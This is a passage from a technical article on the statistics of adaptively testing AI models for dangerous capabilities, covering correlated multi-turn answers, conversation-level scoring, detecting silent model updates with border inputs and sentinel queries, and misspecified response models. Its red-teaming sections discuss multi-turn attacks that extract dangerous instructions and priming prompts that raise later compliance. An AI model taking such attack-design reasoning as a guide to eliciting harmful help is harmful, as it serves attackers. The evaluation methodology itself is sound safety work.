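Survey statisticians have a simpler correction for an average, such as the share of turns in which a model complies with a harmful request. Suppose that any two answers in the same conversation have correlation ρ and that answers in different conversations are independent. With m turns per conversation, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

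design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 100 turns in ten conversations with ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 turns are worth about 27 independent answers. Lengthening the conversations hardly helps, because ten conversations with this correlation can never be worth more than 10/0.3, or about 33, independent answers.

The result also depends on whether the correlation fades as turns get further apart. The last column of the table assumes that it does, with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring turns, 0.09 between turns two apart, and so on.

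| How the evaluator groups 100 turns | Same correlation throughout | Correlation fades with distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions of 1 turn | 100 | 100 |
| 50 conversations of 2 | 77 | 77 |
| 20 conversations of 5 | 45 | 62 |
| 10 conversations of 10 | 27 | 58 |
| 1 conversation of 100 | 3 | 54 |

*Number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average, with a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring turns.*

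These figures apply only to averages. In the carry-over example, the answers were uncorrelated, so the design effect was 1, but the evaluator lost half the information about θ. Correlations between two measurements need a different formula. If the measurements have correlations of ρₓ and ρᵧ between neighbouring turns, n turns count as roughly n(1 − ρₓρᵧ)/(1 + ρₓρᵧ) independent turns. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) gives an example in which 200 turns with correlations of 0.8 and 0.33 count as about 117. Using this formula for an average would overstate the number of independent turns.

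### Evidence that history matters

Schessl measured how strongly neighbouring turns resemble each other in 202 conversations between four people and chatbots on four platforms, using 66 measures of things like vocabulary and shifts in meaning. The measures' average correlations from one turn to the next ranged from −0.39 to 0.92. The highest were for running totals, which include earlier turns by definition. A label for whether the chatbot's reply was manipulative had a median correlation of 0.35, but the language model that assigned the labels was given its previous five labels, which may have made them more alike.

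When Schessl treated all 11,639 turn pairs as independent, 65 links between a measure and a label were statistically significant. When the analysis resampled whole conversations to account for dependence between turns, 30 of those links (46%) were no longer significant. I wouldn't expect the same percentage elsewhere, because one person contributed 79% of the turn pairs, and on three public sets of conversations between 0% and 5% of links lost significance.

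A hard topic can make every turn go badly, so a correlation between earlier replies and later failures doesn't show that one causes the other. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested for a causal effect. They took finished conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the same model write its final answer again. The experiment covered five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and six kinds of task.

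Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 after the edit, but many individual scores changed substantially in both directions. On tasks with a pass-or-fail score, the edit turned 51% of the 595 failures into successes and 15% of the 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened without the edit, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. To separate the edit's effect from this variation, Li and colleagues reran 40 selected conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, with and without the edit. The edited versions scored 0.36 higher on average, so rerunning alone does not explain the improvement in those conversations.

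The same experiments suggest that a single γ for the previous turn is too simple. Removing the model's replies raised scores by 0.22 on function-calling tasks and lowered them by 0.13 on coding tasks, so the carry-over can be harmful or helpful depending on the task. Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements made no difference. A replacement's effect had almost nothing to do with how far the reply was from the end of the conversation. A response model that includes only the previous turn would miss much of this.

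Planting errors in the conversation history gives more direct evidence of carry-over. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason before answering were largely unaffected. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of a conversation also matters.

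Carry-over can also affect one part of a task while having little effect on another. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a 400-step bookkeeping task that required it to number each record and add two figures. The numbering was perfect across 8,000 steps. When Serval changed one number in the history, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Inserting irrelevant text before every step also broke the numbering in all 20 runs, but had no clear effect on the additions. A γ estimated on one type of query may therefore be wrong for another.

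Finally, a query's difficulty can change late in a conversation. In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to the same request asked alone and at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns. The late request contained everything needed to answer it. For nine of the ten models, a judge preferred the late answer less than half the time, with win rates from 34% to 48.5%. The study compared ordinary chat answers, so it doesn't show how much harder a hacking task would become. But it does mean that an evaluator who calibrated a query bank in fresh sessions can't assume that its difficulties hold in the middle of a conversation.

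### Checking for leftover dependence

Psychometricians check for dependence with the Q3 statistic, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. The evaluator fits the response model to the answers of many test-takers and calculates the residual for each answer, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability of success. Q3 for a pair of queries is the correlation between their residuals across test-takers. If ability explains everything the two queries have in common, Q3 should be close to zero. Psychometricians commonly treat a Q3 above 0.20 as a warning of dependence.

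*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applied this check to five benchmarks of separate questions. The average Q3 was at most 0.011 on each, and between 0.2% and 2.1% of pairs exceeded 0.20, probably because they shared a template or topic. Independence was a good approximation for most pairs, but large banks still contain many exceptions. The science benchmark ARC had 842 questions, or about 354,000 pairs, and 1.1% of them (nearly 3,900) exceeded 0.20. An evaluator should avoid putting both questions of such a pair in the same short test.

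This result can't be applied to multi-turn tests because each question stood alone. Some developers of adaptive evaluations skip the Q3 check even for separate items. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) chooses scoring criteria by Fisher information. It states that its guarantee requires local independence, but leaves Q3 to future work.

Q3 needs many test-takers, so it can't be used to test one new model in one conversation. The evaluator can instead correlate each residual with the one before it, but this test is weak. Suppose a = 1 in the carry-over model, and the evaluator ignores γ and matches queries to the running estimate. A correlation of 0.20 then corresponds to γ = 0.8 and an ability estimate 0.4 too high. With 100 turns, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.10, so a bias of 0.4 is only just detectable. A bias of 0.25, as large as the target error in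 the running example, would usually go unnoticed.

A better check is to ask a random half of the queries in fresh sessions and the other half late in conversations, then compare the success rates. With 100 queries in each half and success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about seven percentage points. This comparison can detect dependence on any part of the history, while the correlation of residuals detects only the effect of the previous turn.

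### Resetting the session or scoring the whole conversation

The simplest remedy is to start each query in a fresh session. For single chat prompts, this adds almost no overhead. For an agent, the evaluator has to restore the environment from a saved copy each time and may have to repeat the setup. With fresh sessions, the classical formulas apply again, and difficulties calibrated in fresh sessions are the right ones to use.

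However, resetting the session removes the behaviour being tested if a threshold concerns help that an attacker could extract over a long conversation. Li and colleagues kept the conversation but replaced the model's replies with neutral text. This is a poor compromise, because the edit also turned some successes into failures.

To test attacks that build up over several turns, the evaluator can treat a whole conversation as one query with a single outcome, such as whether the model provided the dangerous instructions within ten turns. The turns can then depend on each other in any way. Only the outcomes of different conversations need to be independent given ability, and resetting between conversations normally ensures this.

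Counting each conversation as one query leaves far fewer answers. If 100 turns form ten conversations, the maximum information at a = 1 falls from 25 units to 2.5. If the conversations discriminate better, with a = 2, they provide up to 10 units. The earlier minimums for an error of 0.25, 60 queries at a = 1 and 15 at a = 2, now apply to whole conversations. A graded outcome, such as how many steps of the attack worked, can recover some of the lost information, but it requires a response model for grades.

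Whole conversations also have to be calibrated on earlier models. This is straightforward for a fixed script. If a human or a program adapts the attack to each reply, the conversations will differ, so the query is the attack procedure rather than its wording. The evaluator has to run the same procedure on every model, but a human attacker who improves with practice will make the later models look more dangerous than they are.

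### Planning several turns ahead

An evaluator who wants to use every answer in a conversation has to plan ahead. The theorems that justify greedy selection assume that answers are independent given ability, and when they are not, greedy selection can be much worse than planning.

For example, suppose a model has θ = 0 and every available task has a = 1 and difficulty 3. Each task provides 0.045 units of information, so five tasks provide 0.23. Suppose also that a preparatory prompt, with no scored answer, adds 2 to the log-odds of success on every later task in the conversation. Each task after this prompt provides 0.197 units, so one preparatory prompt and four tasks provide 0.79 units, over three times as much in the same five turns. A greedy rule would never choose the preparatory prompt, because its immediate information is zero.

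Tulsyan, Khare and colleagues (2013), in *Input design for Bayesian identification of non-linear state-space models*, developed a way to plan a whole sequence of inputs by minimising the posterior Cramér-Rao bound. They were chemical engineers who wanted to find the unknown parameters of a process by varying its inputs. Each input changes a hidden state of the process, which affects all later measurements, much as a prompt can change the rest of a conversation.

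The bound must first cover both the hidden state and the parameters. To bound the parameters alone, the method subtracts the information used to estimate the state. This is the matrix version of the subtraction that halved the information in the carry-over example. The method then adds up the bound over all time steps and searches for the inputs that minimize the total. It does this before any measurements are taken, so the plan does not depend on their results.

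The number of possible input sequences grows very quickly with their length. With two inputs and 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10³⁰. Tulsyan and colleagues therefore generated the sequence at random and optimised only the probabilities of switching from one input to the other. In their most general version, this left three numbers to choose. Even then, the search was difficult because the objective had many local minima.

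In a simulated process with four unknown parameters, the total squared error over 100 steps was 2.02 with purely random inputs and 1.25 with the planned inputs. The corresponding bounds were 0.51 and 0.36. The bounds were far too low to predict the error, but ranking the four input schemes by their bounds gave the right order, which is what a planner needs to choose between them.

This method is hard to use on a language model mainly because it requires equations for how each input changes the state and how the state affects the output. The engineers knew the form of these equations and only had to estimate the parameters. Nobody has comparable equations for how a prompt changes a conversation, and the experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that the effects vary too much between tasks for a simple formula to describe them.

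*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead of equations to plan conversations that identify a hidden object or a murderer from a list of hypotheses. At each turn, the language model proposes three questions and estimates how likely each answer is under each hypothesis. The program builds a tree of possible answers and follow-up questions, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain at the end of every branch. It then works backwards, averaging over the answers and choosing the best follow-up question at each point.

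With DeepSeek-V3.2 and a two-step look-ahead, the method identified the object in 83% of games of 20 Questions, compared with 58% when the model chose its own questions. In the murder cases, it succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 28%. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from planning ahead. An older method, Uncertainty of Thoughts, also looked two steps ahead. It scored 60% on 20 Questions when it eliminated hypotheses after a single contrary answer, and 90% when it only made them less likely. The look-ahead was the same in both versions, so the difference came from how they treated uncertain answers.

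More importantly for red-teaming, Arnould and colleagues assume that an answer depends only on the question and the true hypothesis, not on the earlier dialogue. This is sensible when the facts are fixed, and it saves a lot of computation because the program can reuse a question's probabilities wherever it appears in the tree. But the method then accounts only for what the questioner will learn, not for how the questions will change later answers, so it would assign no value to the preparatory prompt in the example above.

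An evaluator could remove this assumption by estimating the probabilities separately for every branch, but would then lose the savings. With three questions and two possible answers per step, there are 36 branches after two steps and 1,296 after four, and each needs its own estimate for every level of ability considered. The estimates would also be one language model's predictions of how another would respond in a conversation that hasn't happened.

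A more practical approach is to write a few dozen complete conversation plans, including preparatory prompts, and calibrate each one as a single query on earlier models. The evaluator can then choose each conversation by expected information gain, resetting the session before the next one. The evaluator plans ahead while writing the conversations, and calibration measures how well each plan separates stronger models from weaker ones, so there is no need to model individual turns.

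## When the model changes during testing

Fresh sessions stop the evaluator's earlier prompts from affecting later answers, but they don't guarantee that the same model answers every query. Running 300 long agent tasks one after another takes almost three weeks. In that time, the developer or hosting company may change the model, so the early answers may describe a system that no longer exists.

The right response depends on the kind of change:

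- Slow drift moves ability a little at a time, for example if a developer keeps training the model or sends a growing share of requests to a new version.
- A sudden replacement swaps one version for another between two queries.
- A change to the surrounding system leaves the weights alone but alters the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, the safeguards or the hardware.

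*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists cases of the last kind from 2025. The Grok chatbot on X ran with an altered system prompt three times because of rogue employees or bad updates. Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Changing the model version can affect results far more than changing the setup around it. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had older and newer versions of Claude Opus and Gemini judge research papers. Changes to the instructions or the client software moved a model's share of accepted papers by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between old and new versions stayed between 43 and 79 points. This pattern may not carry over to hacking tasks, where success can depend heavily on the tools.

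### An error floor under slow drift

The simplest description of slow drift is a random walk, in which θ changes between queries by a random amount with mean 0 and variance Q. Tichavský, Muravchik and Nehorai (1998), in *Posterior Cramér–Rao Bounds for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Filtering*, worked out the posterior bound for moving quantities like this. For one ability and normally distributed steps, it becomes

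new information = 1/(Q + 1/old information) + information from the query

Before the drift, the bound on the variance is one over the old information. The drift adds Q to this bound. Inverting the result gives the information that remains, and the next answer adds its own information to that. If Q is zero, all the old information remains and the formula is the ordinary sum of the old and new information.

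The proof starts from the joint density of all the answers and every ability along the path. Its information matrix gains a row and a column with each query, but Tichavský and colleagues show that the part for the latest ability can be computed from the previous step alone, without inverting the whole matrix.

Suppose that Q = 0.01 and that every query is perfectly matched with a = 1, so it provides 0.25 units. The information stops growing when the drift destroys as much per step as each answer adds. Setting the new information equal to the old gives

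J = ½(0.25 + √(0.25² + 4 × 0.25/0.01)) ≈ 5.1

The standard deviation of the error therefore never falls below 1/√5.1, or about 0.44, however many queries the evaluator asks.

| Queries | Fixed ability | Drift with Q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 60 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 300 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

*Lower bounds on the standard deviation of the error, for a standard normal prior and matched queries with a = 1.*

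This drift is fast, because ability typically moves by one unit over 100 queries, which is the standard deviation of ability among the models used for calibration. With Q = 0.001, the floor is 0.25, so the running example's target is just about reachable.

More informative queries lower the floor only slowly, because the floor is roughly the fourth root of the ratio of Q to the information per query. Queries with a = 2 quadruple the information but lower the floor only from 0.44 to 0.31. If the drift depends on elapsed time, asking queries four times as fast has about the same effect.

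Under this model, old answers gradually lose their value. Once the error is near the floor, an answer's weight in the estimate halves about every 14 queries. Unknown constants are less of a problem. Tichavský and colleagues show that not knowing a constant doesn't change the eventual floor for the moving quantity, as long as information about the constant keeps accumulating. An unknown but stable carry-over effect would therefore slow the evaluator down without raising the floor.

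### A bound that uses the answers already seen

The recursion averages over all the abilities a model might have and all the answers it might give. The evaluator can calculate it before testing, but it can't respond to what the test reveals. Zheng, Ozdemir and colleagues (2012), in *New Conditional Posterior Cramér-Rao Lower Bounds for Nonlinear Sequential Bayesian Estimation*, treat the past answers as known and average only over what is still uncertain. In the most direct version, the evaluator takes the current posterior, widens it to allow for drift, and uses the result as the prior for the next query. If the posterior is roughly normal with variance v, then

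mean squared error after the next answer ≥ 1 / (1/(v + Q) + average information of the query)

As with a fixed ability, minimising this bound means choosing the query with the highest average Fisher information. Here the average is taken over the widened posterior.

The conditional bound is most useful when the tested model is unusual. Suppose the answers so far put its ability near 3, but the hardest query in the bank has difficulty 1. Each answer provides only about 0.1 units of information, and at that rate the floor rises from 0.44 to about 0.55. A bound averaged over the prior would hardly reflect this, because few models in the prior are that strong. In two simulated runs of a standard tracking problem, Zheng and colleagues found that the conditional bounds followed the actual error more closely than the averaged bound, which was too optimistic.

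For one ability, the calculation needs only the usual grid, with the posterior blurred slightly between queries. Harder problems need a particle filter, which represents the posterior by many sampled values, moves each one at random to imitate the drift, and reweights them after each answer. *Online Bayesian Experimental Design for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (Pérez-Vieites, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) uses nested particle filters to choose experiments by expected information gain while a hidden state changes. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of experiments, because the method never reprocesses the whole history. However, the method chooses experiments to learn the system's fixed parameters, and it averages over the changing state. An evaluator who wants to know the model's current ability would have to choose queries to learn the changing state instead.

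### Why a random walk describes updates badly

Suppose that an update raises a model's ability by one unit once in 100 queries. The average squared movement per query is 0.01, the same as in the drift example, but the random walk works poorly both before and after the update. Before the update, the evaluator discounts old answers unnecessarily, so the bound on the error after 60 matched queries is 0.44 instead of 0.25. After the update, the estimate needs about 14 answers to close half the gap to the new ability and 28 to close three-quarters, while the reported standard deviation stays at 0.44. With Q = 0.01, a one-unit jump is ten standard deviations, so it has almost no probability under the random walk.

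A better description is that ability stays constant between occasional change points. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects monitoring language models to the classical problem of detecting these changes quickly with few false alarms. It also notes that old calibration guarantees may have to be suspended and rebuilt after an alarm.

The scored queries detect a change in the model slowly. On a matched query with a = 1, a one-unit rise in ability lifts the success rate from 50% to 73%, which gives 0.11 nats of evidence per answer. Reaching 100-to-1 evidence of a change takes about 42 answers, most of a 60-query budget. The evaluator needs a way to notice a change that uses less of the budget.

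### How often served models change

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one provider) from ten providers for over four months. Every hour, their program sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the reply's most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words). These log probabilities fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the program compared averages from adjacent 24-hour windows and flagged only shifts far outside an endpoint's normal variation.

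The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed none. No provider confirmed a specific change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software.

If changes arrive at a constant rate of 0.86 per year, the chance of a change is about 1% during a four-day test and 5% during a twenty-day test. At Fireworks, the provider with the highest rate (2.2 per year), the chance over twenty days would be 11%. An unreleased model that its developer is still working on may change much more often.

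Choosing a fixed version name only partly solves the problem. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers that sell access to their own models. Only five documented identifiers that let customers pin a single snapshot, and none gave outsiders a way to check that the served model was the one in the published safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten releases in nineteen months.

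Even a pinned model's behavior can change over time. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one pinned model's answers in June and August. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and before none in August. One component of the measured bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so a single summary score could have hidden the change.

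How a model is hosted can also affect its behaviour. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored the model Kimi-K2 at several providers in November 2025. The endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, was completely stable, while nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint detected a change. In December, another provider, Parasail, confirmed that a detected change came from moving to different hardware after a machine failed.

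### Border Input Tracking

Log probabilities are a sensitive way to detect model changes, but only 23% of the endpoints that the 2025 study could reach return them. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the first token of each reply. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The sampling temperature τ then determines how strongly the model favours the highest score, because each token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/τ). Now suppose that someone changes the weights slightly in some direction. Each token's logit moves at its own rate, and the Fisher information that one output token carries about the change is

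information = (1/τ²) × variance of those rates

where the variance weights each token by its probability. This is the Fisher information of the network's weights along one direction. It also determines how well any test can do. If the evaluator draws n tokens and the weights have moved by a small distance ε, the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches the change 90% of the time once n × ε² × information reaches about 8.6. A prompt with 100 times the information therefore needs a hundredth of the samples.

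When only two tokens are plausible, let g be the gap between their logits, P the probability of the leading token, and τ the temperature. The information about g is P(1 − P)/τ², which is the two-parameter logistic formula with 1/τ as the discrimination and g as the distance between ability and difficulty. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the curve of P against g steeper around g = 0.

| Temperature | Exact tie | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 1 |
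|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 19.7 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 0.45 | practically 0 |

*Information that one output token provides about the logit gap.*

According to the phase-transition theorem of Chauvin and colleagues, as the temperature approaches zero, so does the information if a single token has the highest logit. If two or more tokens tie for the highest logit, the information grows without limit for almost every direction in which the weights could move. The exceptions are directions that change all the tied logits equally. A very steep test item behaves the same way.

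Exact ties should almost never occur between real numbers, but computers round logits to limited precision, and small variations in the hardware's calculations also produce mixed outputs. The method can therefore find border inputs by trial and error, without calculating any Fisher information:

1. Send random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature, and keep those that give more than one first token. Three tries minimise the cost of the search unless over 75% of prompts are border inputs.
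2. Sample each chosen prompt 50 times as a reference.
3. At each later check, sample five of these prompts three times each and compare the frequencies of the tokens with the reference.

Even a small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. If all five prompts are evenly tied between two tokens, an unchanged model will give three identical tokens for each prompt only about once in 1,000 checks.

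The method had to distinguish nine small open-weight models from copies altered by fine-tuning, deleted weights or random noise. When one altered and one unaltered model were picked at random, it gave the altered model the higher change score about 90% of the time. Hourly checks at this accuracy would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The closest competitor that also uses only output tokens reached 88% at $67 a year, about 30 times as much. Border inputs also detected a single step of fine-tuning, with a score of 87%.

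Chauvin and colleagues then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of endpoints with 1,000 prompts each, and on 78% with 2,000 prompts and extra effort for reasoning models. They excluded expensive endpoints, so these results are weak evidence about the newest frontier models. On two endpoints the method failed because the provider hid the model's reasoning, including the first token, which could be a common obstacle for frontier models.

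Daily checks of an earlier set of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes in eight. This is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study, although the period was short and the endpoints were different. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of the eight, in which the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

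B3IT uses Fisher information to find good prompts for real language models, but it is meant to detect change rather than measure ability. The evaluator can't tell from a broken tie whether the model has become better at hacking or just runs on different chips. Border inputs are also specific to a model, so the evaluator has to search for new ones after a change.

### Sentinel queries and old answers

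A practical test can combine border inputs with a few sentinel queries, which the evaluator repeats throughout the test to check that the model still behaves as before:

1. Pin a dated version and record the date, settings, system prompt, tools and host. For an unreleased model, ask the developer to freeze the whole deployment until the test ends.
2. Before the first scored query, collect reference answers to the border inputs, to some ability queries with success rates near 50%, and to some harmful requests that the safeguards should block.
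3. Repeat these sentinels in fresh sessions before each batch of scored queries and after the last one.
4. Test whether the answers have changed.
5. If they have, discard the old answers, reduce their weight or start again.

Harmful requests belong in the set because a new safeguard may change the replies to dangerous prompts but not to random tokens. *RADE* (2026) suggests measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome changes between versions, for example from a refusal to an answer. This measure misses answers that become more useful to an attacker, so the evaluator also has to score their content.

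If border inputs are unavailable, simple multiple-choice prompts can replace them. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a few letters, numbers or colours and compare how often it picks each one. Across 16 models, the test detected most substitutions of one model for another using 250 requests, and in their cost analysis such a check cost less than five cents. A change in settings alone can also trigger an alarm.

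Repeated checks require a test that allows for repetition, because a 5% false-alarm rate at each check soon produces a false alarm. Leshin and colleagues use e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid however often the evaluator checks. If nothing has changed, the chance that the accumulated evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Each check uses 800 short requests, and after an alarm the latest answers become the new reference. In trials with deliberate changes, the method detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check. A small reduction in temperature took 18 checks to detect.

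When the sentinels show no change, the evaluator should report how large a change they could have missed, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does. With a = 1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, fifty runs of ability queries before and fifty after have an 80% chance of detecting a rise only if it is about 1.2 units or more. At $48 per task, each set of fifty would cost $2,400, so ability sentinels should be cheap prompts where possible.

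After an alarm, the evaluator should drop the answers collected since the last clean check, because they could come from either version. The value of the earlier answers depends on how far ability may have moved. Suppose 60 matched queries had reduced the standard deviation to 0.25. If the change was minor and probably moved ability by about 0.3, the new standard deviation is √(0.25² + 0.3²) = 0.39, and the 60 old answers are now as informative as about 22 answers from the new version. This is one step of the recursive bound with Q = 0.09. If a new version could differ by a whole unit, the old answers are practically useless.

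The evaluator can't repair old answers by adding a constant to θ. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites evidence that an update can make a model worse at particular tasks while its average improves. (Keeping item parameters current for a production agent that evolves all the time is a related problem, which belongs with the results on real models.)

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when the model underlying a company's AI agent changes, the company should suspend the agent, delete the old baseline and data, and validate the agent again, with no exceptions for the higher-risk tiers. An evaluator who needs a clear decision about a threshold can usually follow the same rule, because starting again adds little to the expected number of queries. If there is a 5% chance that the model changes once, at a random point in the test, the increase is about 2.5%.

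## When the response model is wrong

Even with fresh sessions and a frozen model, a test can give the wrong result because the response model doesn't describe how the tested model answers. Suppose that the evaluator has sent 60 matched queries with a = 1 and reports a standard deviation of 0.25. The new model's training data included tasks much like these, so each chosen query is 0.4 easier for it than the bank states, although the model is no better at hacking in general. The estimate of θ is then about 0.4 too high, and the typical error is

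√(0.25² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.47

This is nearly twice the reported figure, and more queries hardly help. With 300 queries, the standard deviation falls to 0.11, but the total error falls only to 0.41. The ordinary bound leaves out the bias because its derivation assumes that every query's a and b are correct.

Errors that vary from query to query do much less harm. If each query's difficulty is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.4, the errors largely cancel over 60 queries and shift the estimate by about 0.05.

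### The misspecified Cramér-Rao bound

As answers accumulate under a wrong response model, the maximum-likelihood estimate settles on the pseudo-true value. This is the ability at which the model's predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the example, it is θ + 0.4. Khatib, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Misspecified Cramér-Rao Bound*, examine the standard limit on the error around this value:

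mean squared error around the pseudo-true value ≥ A⁻¹BA⁻¹

A is the average curvature of the assumed log-likelihood, so it measures how precise the answers are under the wrong model. B is the average squared slope of the same log-likelihood. Both averages use the real probabilities of the answers. The formula is called a sandwich because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. If the response model is right, A and B both equal the Fisher information, and the formula reduces to the ordinary bound. If leftover correlation between answers makes B three times as large as A, the standard deviation is 73% higher than the ordinary formula gives.

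When all the difficulties are off by the same 0.4, A and B are equal and the misspecified bound is no higher than the ordinary one. To get the error in ability itself, the evaluator would have to add the squared distance between θ and the pseudo-true value. The evaluator can estimate A and B from the answers, but not that distance.

Khatib and colleagues also point out that the misspecified bound applies only to a class of estimators that includes maximum likelihood under the assumed model, and not, as is commonly believed, to every estimator whose average equals the pseudo-true value. Suppose an analyst takes ten measurements of one quantity and assumes that each has variance 1, but one actually has variance 0.01. The plain average meets the bound exactly, with a variance of about 0.09, but the precise measurement alone has a variance of 0.01. An evaluator who finds out which queries are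 reliable may therefore do better than the bound suggests.

### Why adaptive selection can make the error larger

The pseudo-true value depends on which queries the evaluator sends. Suppose only the queries with difficulties near 1 are miscalibrated. A test spread over the whole bank contains few of them, but an adaptive test of a model near the cut score consists almost entirely of them, because they are the most informative queries under the response model.

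Adaptive selection also favours queries whose discrimination, a, was overestimated. Fisher information grows with the square of a, so a query whose estimated a is too high by chance gets a high score and the evaluator sends it. In simulations, *Estimability before accuracy* found a typical error in a of 1.29 with 40 test-takers and still 0.36 with 200, although the true values were no higher than about 2.

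For example, take a bank of 300 queries that all have a true discrimination of 1, estimated with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.36. The 30 queries with the highest estimates will average about 1.63. If their difficulties match the target model's ability, the evaluator will report a standard deviation of 0.22 for the ability estimate, while the lower bound with the true discriminations is 0.34. A stopping rule based on the reported figure would end the test too early.

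Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, measured how calibration error affects ability estimates. They simulated a bank of 300 items calibrated on 100, 300 or 500 people per item, then ran adaptive tests of 20 to 40 items. Ignoring calibration error biased the estimates, especially for very strong and very weak test-takers. In the worst cases, the bias was 40% of the standard deviation of ability in the calibration sample. The bias at the extremes is especially worrying for tests of frontier models.

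Fink and colleagues found that, in the most extreme cases, subtracting an estimate of the bias reduced it by 33%. Also averaging each item's information over its plausible parameters raised the reduction to 69%. A fully Bayesian method reduced the bias by 84%. It stores thousands of plausible pairs of a and b for each item and averages over them both when choosing items and when updating the posterior. Its errors with 100 people per item were about as small as with 300 or 500. The simulations assumed that every item follows the two-parameter formula, so they show that the method handles random calibration error but don't test how it handles a wrong formula.

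Simply penalising items with high estimated discrimination may achieve little. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test*, a study of a health questionnaire, found a correlation of 0.82 between the items' estimated discriminations and the standard errors of those estimates. Lowering the highest estimates to allow for their larger standard errors would have barely changed the ranking, because they were so far above the rest.

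### Designs that allow for a wrong model

Several recent methods try to choose experiments that remain useful when the model is wrong. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, start from the error in predicting new outcomes. Write f* for the true curve, f̄ for the closest curve that the assumed model can produce, and f̂ for the curve fitted to the data. The mean squared prediction error is then

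average of (f̄ − f*)² + average of (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × average of (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

where the averages run over the situations in which the experimenter will use the predictions. No choice of experiments can change the first term. The last term is negative if the fitted curve's errors tend to offset the model's own, and Tang and colleagues call experiments that encourage this de-amplifying.

They also prove an upper bound on the error, which grows when the test is unrepresentative of the situations that arise in use. The bound includes a multiplier, the largest ratio of a situation's frequency in use to its frequency in the test. If one kind of task makes up 40% of realistic attacks but only 4% of the test queries, the multiplier is at least ten.

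Tang and colleagues' selection rule, R-IDeA, multiplies expected information gain by separate factors for representativeness and de-amplification. They tested it on fitting a straight line to curved data, finding sources of sound, and choosing when to take blood samples after a drug dose. When the model was wrong, R-IDeA had the lowest prediction error in all three cases, beating both random selection and ordinary expected information gain. In the sound and drug problems, the experiments it chose were also less representative than those chosen by the other three methods, so representativeness can't explain its advantage there.

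Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, had worse results with R-IDeA. On their own drug problem with a wrong model, its error was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the chart. Their alternative changes the Bayesian update, replacing the likelihood with

exp(−ω × loss)

where the loss measures how badly an ability fits the answer and ω sets how much the experimenter trusts the data. They then choose experiments by a version of expected information gain that uses the same loss. In the simplest case, the update just raises the likelihood to the power ω. With ω = 0.5, 60 answers count as 30, and the standard deviation in the running example rises from 0.25 to 0.34.

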